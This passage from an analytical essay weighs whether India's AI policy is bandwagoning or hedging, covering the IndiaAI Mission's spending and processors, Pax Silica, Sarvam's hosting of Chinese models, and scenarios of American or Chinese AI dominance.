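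Many developing countries reply that dependence itself is the problem. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries risk entrenching their reliance on foreign AI, some of it trained on their own data. The G77 says the next divide will be over the capacity to develop, adapt and govern AI, as well as access to it. Cheaper software would not solve the problem described in Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire*, in which a city buys foreign policing software and later finds that it cannot inspect the code, or challenge the vendor without risking its loans and updates.

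The South Centre asks for benefit sharing in the same statement, so the two aims are compatible. A leader could partly meet both by handing over model weights and training local engineers, but those are the things a dominant state would have the least reason to share.

Past behaviour suggests that most governments would accept the benefits of the dominant state's AI while still objecting to their dependence on it. Many states that denounced multinational companies in the 1970s were competing for their investment by the 1990s. Poorer countries would probably accept foreign AI in the same way, especially if their neighbours already had. Larger developing countries such as Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa have more to lose from foreign control and more people who could run an alternative. If they paid to run a weaker model of their own when a better foreign one was free, that would be much stronger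 evidence that they valued independence over the benefits than any statement they made at the UN.

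## India's strategic autonomy applied to advanced AI

India pays to build AI models that are weaker than the foreign ones its citizens can already use, often for free. Its government defends the expense as strategic autonomy, the doctrine that India should decide each question according to its own interests and never depend on one partner so heavily that it cannot refuse that partner's demands. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's senior civil servant, wants "a judicious mix" of measures to preserve that autonomy in AI, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*.

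Strategic autonomy allows India to form close partnerships, even against a particular opponent, provided it can turn down the partner's next request. This differs from non-alignment, India's Cold War policy of avoiding both superpowers' military blocs. Neutrality is narrower, since a neutral state only promises to stay out of other countries' wars. Governments can describe almost any agreement as consistent with a doctrine as flexible as strategic autonomy, so India's conduct under pressure is a better guide to its policy than its speeches.

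### From the Soviet treaty to several partners at once

India signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union in August 1971. It expected a war with Pakistan, and the United States, Pakistan's ally, had just begun to improve relations with China. Each side promised to consult the other immediately if either was attacked or threatened, and the Soviet Union declared that it respected India's non-alignment. During the war that December, the Soviet Union vetoed ceasefire resolutions at the UN while Indian troops advanced. India accepted this help but never joined the Soviet military bloc.

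India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because India would have had to forgo nuclear weapons while China kept its own. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon two years later. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, calling the explosion peaceful, and tested five more in May 1998. The United States and Japan imposed sanctions, but the United States lifted most of its own by late 2001 and secured an exemption for India from nuclear trade rules in 2008.

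India now deals with several great powers at once, but its autonomy can still bring economic penalties. It belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, and to BRICS with Russia and China. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian crude rose from about 2 per cent of India's oil imports to more than a third. In August 2025 President Trump added a 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods because of those purchases, bringing the total tariff to 50 per cent.

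### India's chips, models and data centres

The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees over five years, or about $1.25 billion at the time. (A crore is ten million.) About 44 per cent is for computing power and 19 per cent for models, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). But the mission spent only 19 crore rupees in its first financial year. The government later cut the second year's budget from 2,000 crore to 800 crore, and allocated 1,000 crore for the third. Even if the mission spends all of that, it will have used less than a fifth of its five-year budget by March 2027.

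By June 2026 the mission had made more than 45,000 AI processors available, with a target of 100,000 by the end of the year. Private companies own the processors and rent them out at subsidised prices. If all 45,000 were H100s, they would be about a quarter of one per cent of the world stock that Stanford counted. The hardware comes from foreign suppliers including Nvidia, AMD and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). India approved a second chip-making programme in July, worth 127,500 crore rupees, but the country's first factories will mostly package chips or make older kinds, so it will need foreign AI processors for years.

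Many of the processors also seem to be idle. Financial Express cites a finding that nearly 80 per cent are unused. It also cites an October analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, which attributes the weak demand to how few Indian start-ups train models and to Indian IT companies' preference for global cloud services. By the end of July the mission had granted 237 projects 9.3 million processor-hours, which 45,000 processors could supply in under nine days. That total may leave out the large allocations to companies building national models.

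The mission is supporting 20 models from 12 start-ups. Sarvam, the best known, used subsidised processors to train a model with 105 billion parameters from scratch and published its weights in February 2026. Krishnan says the government is now helping it work towards a model with a trillion parameters. An official told Business Standard that some domestic models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models (*Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*, 2026). The official did not name a test, so the figure means little.

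The computation used in training is easier to compare. EKA-1, a model from the start-up Soket, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives at most 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, just over a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. EKA-1 can run without an internet connection, which may matter more to a defence ministry than its rank.

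Google and Microsoft plan to spend 26 times the IndiaAI Mission's whole budget in India. In late 2025 Google announced $15 billion over five years for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft announced $17.5 billion over four years for India. The Indian government encourages this investment, and its 2026 budget gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on sales to foreign customers served from Indian data centres. Google and Microsoft would still have to obey an American order to stop serving India.

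### What India signed and what it left unsigned

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the global AI summits to be held in a developing country. The government presented it as a way to give the Global South a larger voice. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on wider access to AI. Because the commitments were voluntary, India could bring the two rivals together without asking either to make concessions.

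During the summit India also joined Pax Silica, Washington's supply-chain coalition. ETV Bharat's *US Announces New 'Pax Silica' Initiative With 8 Nations* (2025) notes that India was the only Quad member left out when the coalition launched two months earlier. Ashok Swain's *Why India has no place in the ‘Pax Silica’ order* attributed the omission to a lack of trust, arguing that Washington wanted partners who would accept its lead "without constant hedging". Swain expected lasting damage, but India had joined by February, after the two governments agreed on the outline of a trade deal.

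India had practical reasons to join Pax Silica. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that membership would help India build a complete semiconductor industry, according to Financial Express' *India-US sign Pax Silica declaration*. In a joint statement on an AI partnership issued at the same time, India and the United States promised to cooperate on data-centre investment and access to processors. Membership also gave India some protection from dependence on China. China does about 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth processing, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. The November declaration that India signed, as reprinted by Tulsa Today, calls for "reducing excessive dependencies". An Indian diplomat could also apply that phrase to American cloud services.

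India chaired BRICS in 2026 but did not join Brazil, Indonesia and Russia in founding China's World AI Cooperation Organization. It was also not among the first signatories of the September call for control of frontier AI, according to Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. Britain, France and Japan were not among them either, so India's absence is weak evidence of deference to Washington.

Remarks that week by the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, suggest another motive. He wanted developing countries to share home-grown AI tools and make sure their concerns "do not get deprioritised", according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*. India spent decades objecting to a nuclear treaty that froze other countries' advantages, and it has reason to be careful about capability thresholds. The training cap in MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, could already apply to EKA-1. A lawyer writing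 in The Indian Express' *Best of Both Sides* nevertheless urged India to endorse the September call, because a country that uses frontier models widely without building them gains from independent testing.

### The case for bandwagoning and the case for hedging

The argument that India is bandwagoning has four premises:

1. The United States leads in chips and investment, and India chose to join its coalition.
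2. India joined for gains, namely processors, factories and data centres.
3. It stayed out of the rival Chinese organisation.
4. Its spending on alternatives is tiny beside the American investment it has invited.

This is what Schweller calls bandwagoning for profit. Walt might instead call it balancing against China, the nearer threat. That would explain India's choice of partner, but not how much India is willing to depend on it.

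The case that India is hedging rests on the options it has kept. It still buys Russian weapons, sits in BRICS with China and funds its own AI models. On 16 November, the day after India signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Indian AI company Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that sells access to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. The models run in India on Sarvam's infrastructure, and the company says it processes more than 450 billion tokens a day with one DeepSeek model. In *Why is Sarvam AI offering Chinese AI models*, Barik describes a choice between two kinds of sovereignty: owning the models and controlling the machines they run on.

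Many Indians criticised Sarvam, a state-backed national champion, for selling Chinese models. Aryan (2026) reports in *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* that Krishnan defended the company on 25 November and said the government itself was using some of these services. Rai reports in *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* that the founders told Bloomberg private investors had paid for the chips.

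Both arguments fit the record so far, but they predict different behaviour.

| What to watch | If India is bandwagoning | If India is hedging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington asks India to stop hosting Chinese models | India drops them and buys American ones | India refuses, or waits until its own models can replace them |
| India restricts foreign models in critical departments | The ban covers only Chinese models | The ban covers American models too |
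| The IndiaAI Mission's next budgets | The money stays unspent | Spending rises, and the state buys processors of its own |
| Washington objects to Indian dealings with Chinese-led bodies | India withdraws | India keeps some contact |

On present evidence, India's policy is better described as hedging than as bandwagoning, or aligning with the dominant state. Business Standard reports that officials are considering telling critical departments to avoid frontier models from all non-Indian companies, including OpenAI as well as DeepSeek. But this is only a proposal, and India has spent very little on alternatives to foreign AI. If most of the budget is still unspent in 2028, India will in practice be bandwagoning.

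### Indian critics of dependence and of sovereign models

Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, warned in November that foreign models could make India a digital colony, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Sarvam sells an alternative to those models, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities*, a column in The Indian Express with no such interest, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls for keeping Chinese models out of government systems and relying less on American ones, citing the June cut-off.

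Others question India's priorities. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), Sahdev argues that computing gets cheaper every year without Indian subsidies, while nobody else will collect good data in India's many languages. In *India's AI opportunity lies beyond the race for bigger models* (2026), former minister Suresh Prabhu and Shobhit Mathur see little strategic value in building the second-best version of someone else's model. They want India to stay in the AI race but also to investigate why the human brain learns from so few examples.

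Sahdev's argument is strong for ordinary commerce but fails in a cut-off, when the price of chips would matter less than whether anyone would sell them. Prabhu and Mathur have a point that being second brings no lasting advantage, but a second-best model that runs during an embargo is still useful. In *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, Srinivasan (2026) proposes a more practical standard, which is that India should own enough of each layer that no foreign decision can switch off a hospital or a court, and should have tested fallback systems by 2030. India could meet that standard with adapted open models, and much of the necessary hardware is already in the country.

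### If the United States dominated AI

Under American dominance, India would lose its ability to play suppliers off against each other. Anirudh Suri, an investor and scholar at Carnegie India, wants India, France and Japan to pool talent and computing power and threaten to switch technologies if Washington restricts access (Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*). The threat would be credible in 2026, when good Chinese models are free to download. But if those models fell generations behind American ones, switching would hurt India far more than the United States.

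India's 1998 nuclear tests suggest that some autonomy can survive without a second superpower. More than six years after the Soviet Union collapsed, India defied the United States, and it recovered its position within a decade. It could do so because its own scientists had built the bomb, and sanctions could not take it away. Models stored on chips already installed in India would give it similar protection, but only for a while, because it could not make replacement chips. If all 45,000 of the mission's processors were H100s, they could hold at most about 1,300 copies of Kimi K3, or one for every 1.1 million Indians. India could keep essential services running this way.

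India also has less to bargain with than its size suggests. If 100 million Indians paid $5 a month for AI, developers would earn $6 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of what the largest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026. A dominant leader would not want to lose that market, but could afford to.

India's engineers are harder to replace. The country has nearly 20 per cent of the world's chip design engineers, according to NDTV's *India's Exclusion From US' Pax Silica Club Isn't A Snub*, and many work there for foreign companies. If they suddenly stopped work, American chips would be delayed. But the government could force them to stop only by closing offices that employ its own citizens, and many of the engineers could move abroad. If AI could design chips and write most software, India would lose this leverage and much of the income from its largest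 service export.

American dominance could also make India less useful to Washington. The United States has courted India since 2005 partly as a counterweight to China. If China fell far behind in AI, the United States would need that counterweight less and would be less willing to make exceptions for India. India would probably keep its formal freedom to refuse alliances and vote as it liked at the UN. It would buy American AI for most purposes and keep domestic systems for the armed forces and essential services.

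### If China dominated AI

India would see Chinese dominance as a military threat from the start. The two countries still dispute their Himalayan border, and a clash there in June 2020 killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers. India then banned TikTok and hundreds of other Chinese apps. China also arms Pakistan, and a senior Indian general said that China had given Pakistan live intelligence on Indian deployments during the four-day conflict of May 2025. With dominant AI, China could find Indian units faster and pass their locations to Pakistan without joining the fighting.

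If China were pulling ahead but had not yet won, India would probably move much closer to the United States and Japan. It has compromised on non-alignment under threat before. In 1962 Jawaharlal Nehru, the founder of non-alignment, asked the United States for fighter squadrons to defend Indian cities, and in 1971 Indira Gandhi signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that included a promise to consult in a crisis. An AI agreement with a similar promise would follow the 1971 precedent, and India could still describe it as consistent with strategic autonomy.

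Once China's dominance was complete, the United States could no longer supply an AI system equal to China's, though it would have good reason to share what it had. India's roughly 180 nuclear warheads would then matter more than its market or engineers. They would probably deter an invasion or an attempt to overthrow the government, but they would do little against cyberattacks or the seizure of a remote ridge, because nobody would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons over either. India's arsenal is also far smaller than Russia's, so China might be able to neutralise it sooner with better sensors and missile defences.

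Indian companies could keep running the Chinese models they had already downloaded, but the government would have much stronger reason to fear hidden behaviour in them. It would probably remove them from sensitive systems and accept weaker American or Indian replacements. India would probably resist Chinese territorial demands even at considerable economic cost, but make concessions on trade and technical standards to avoid a war it could not win.
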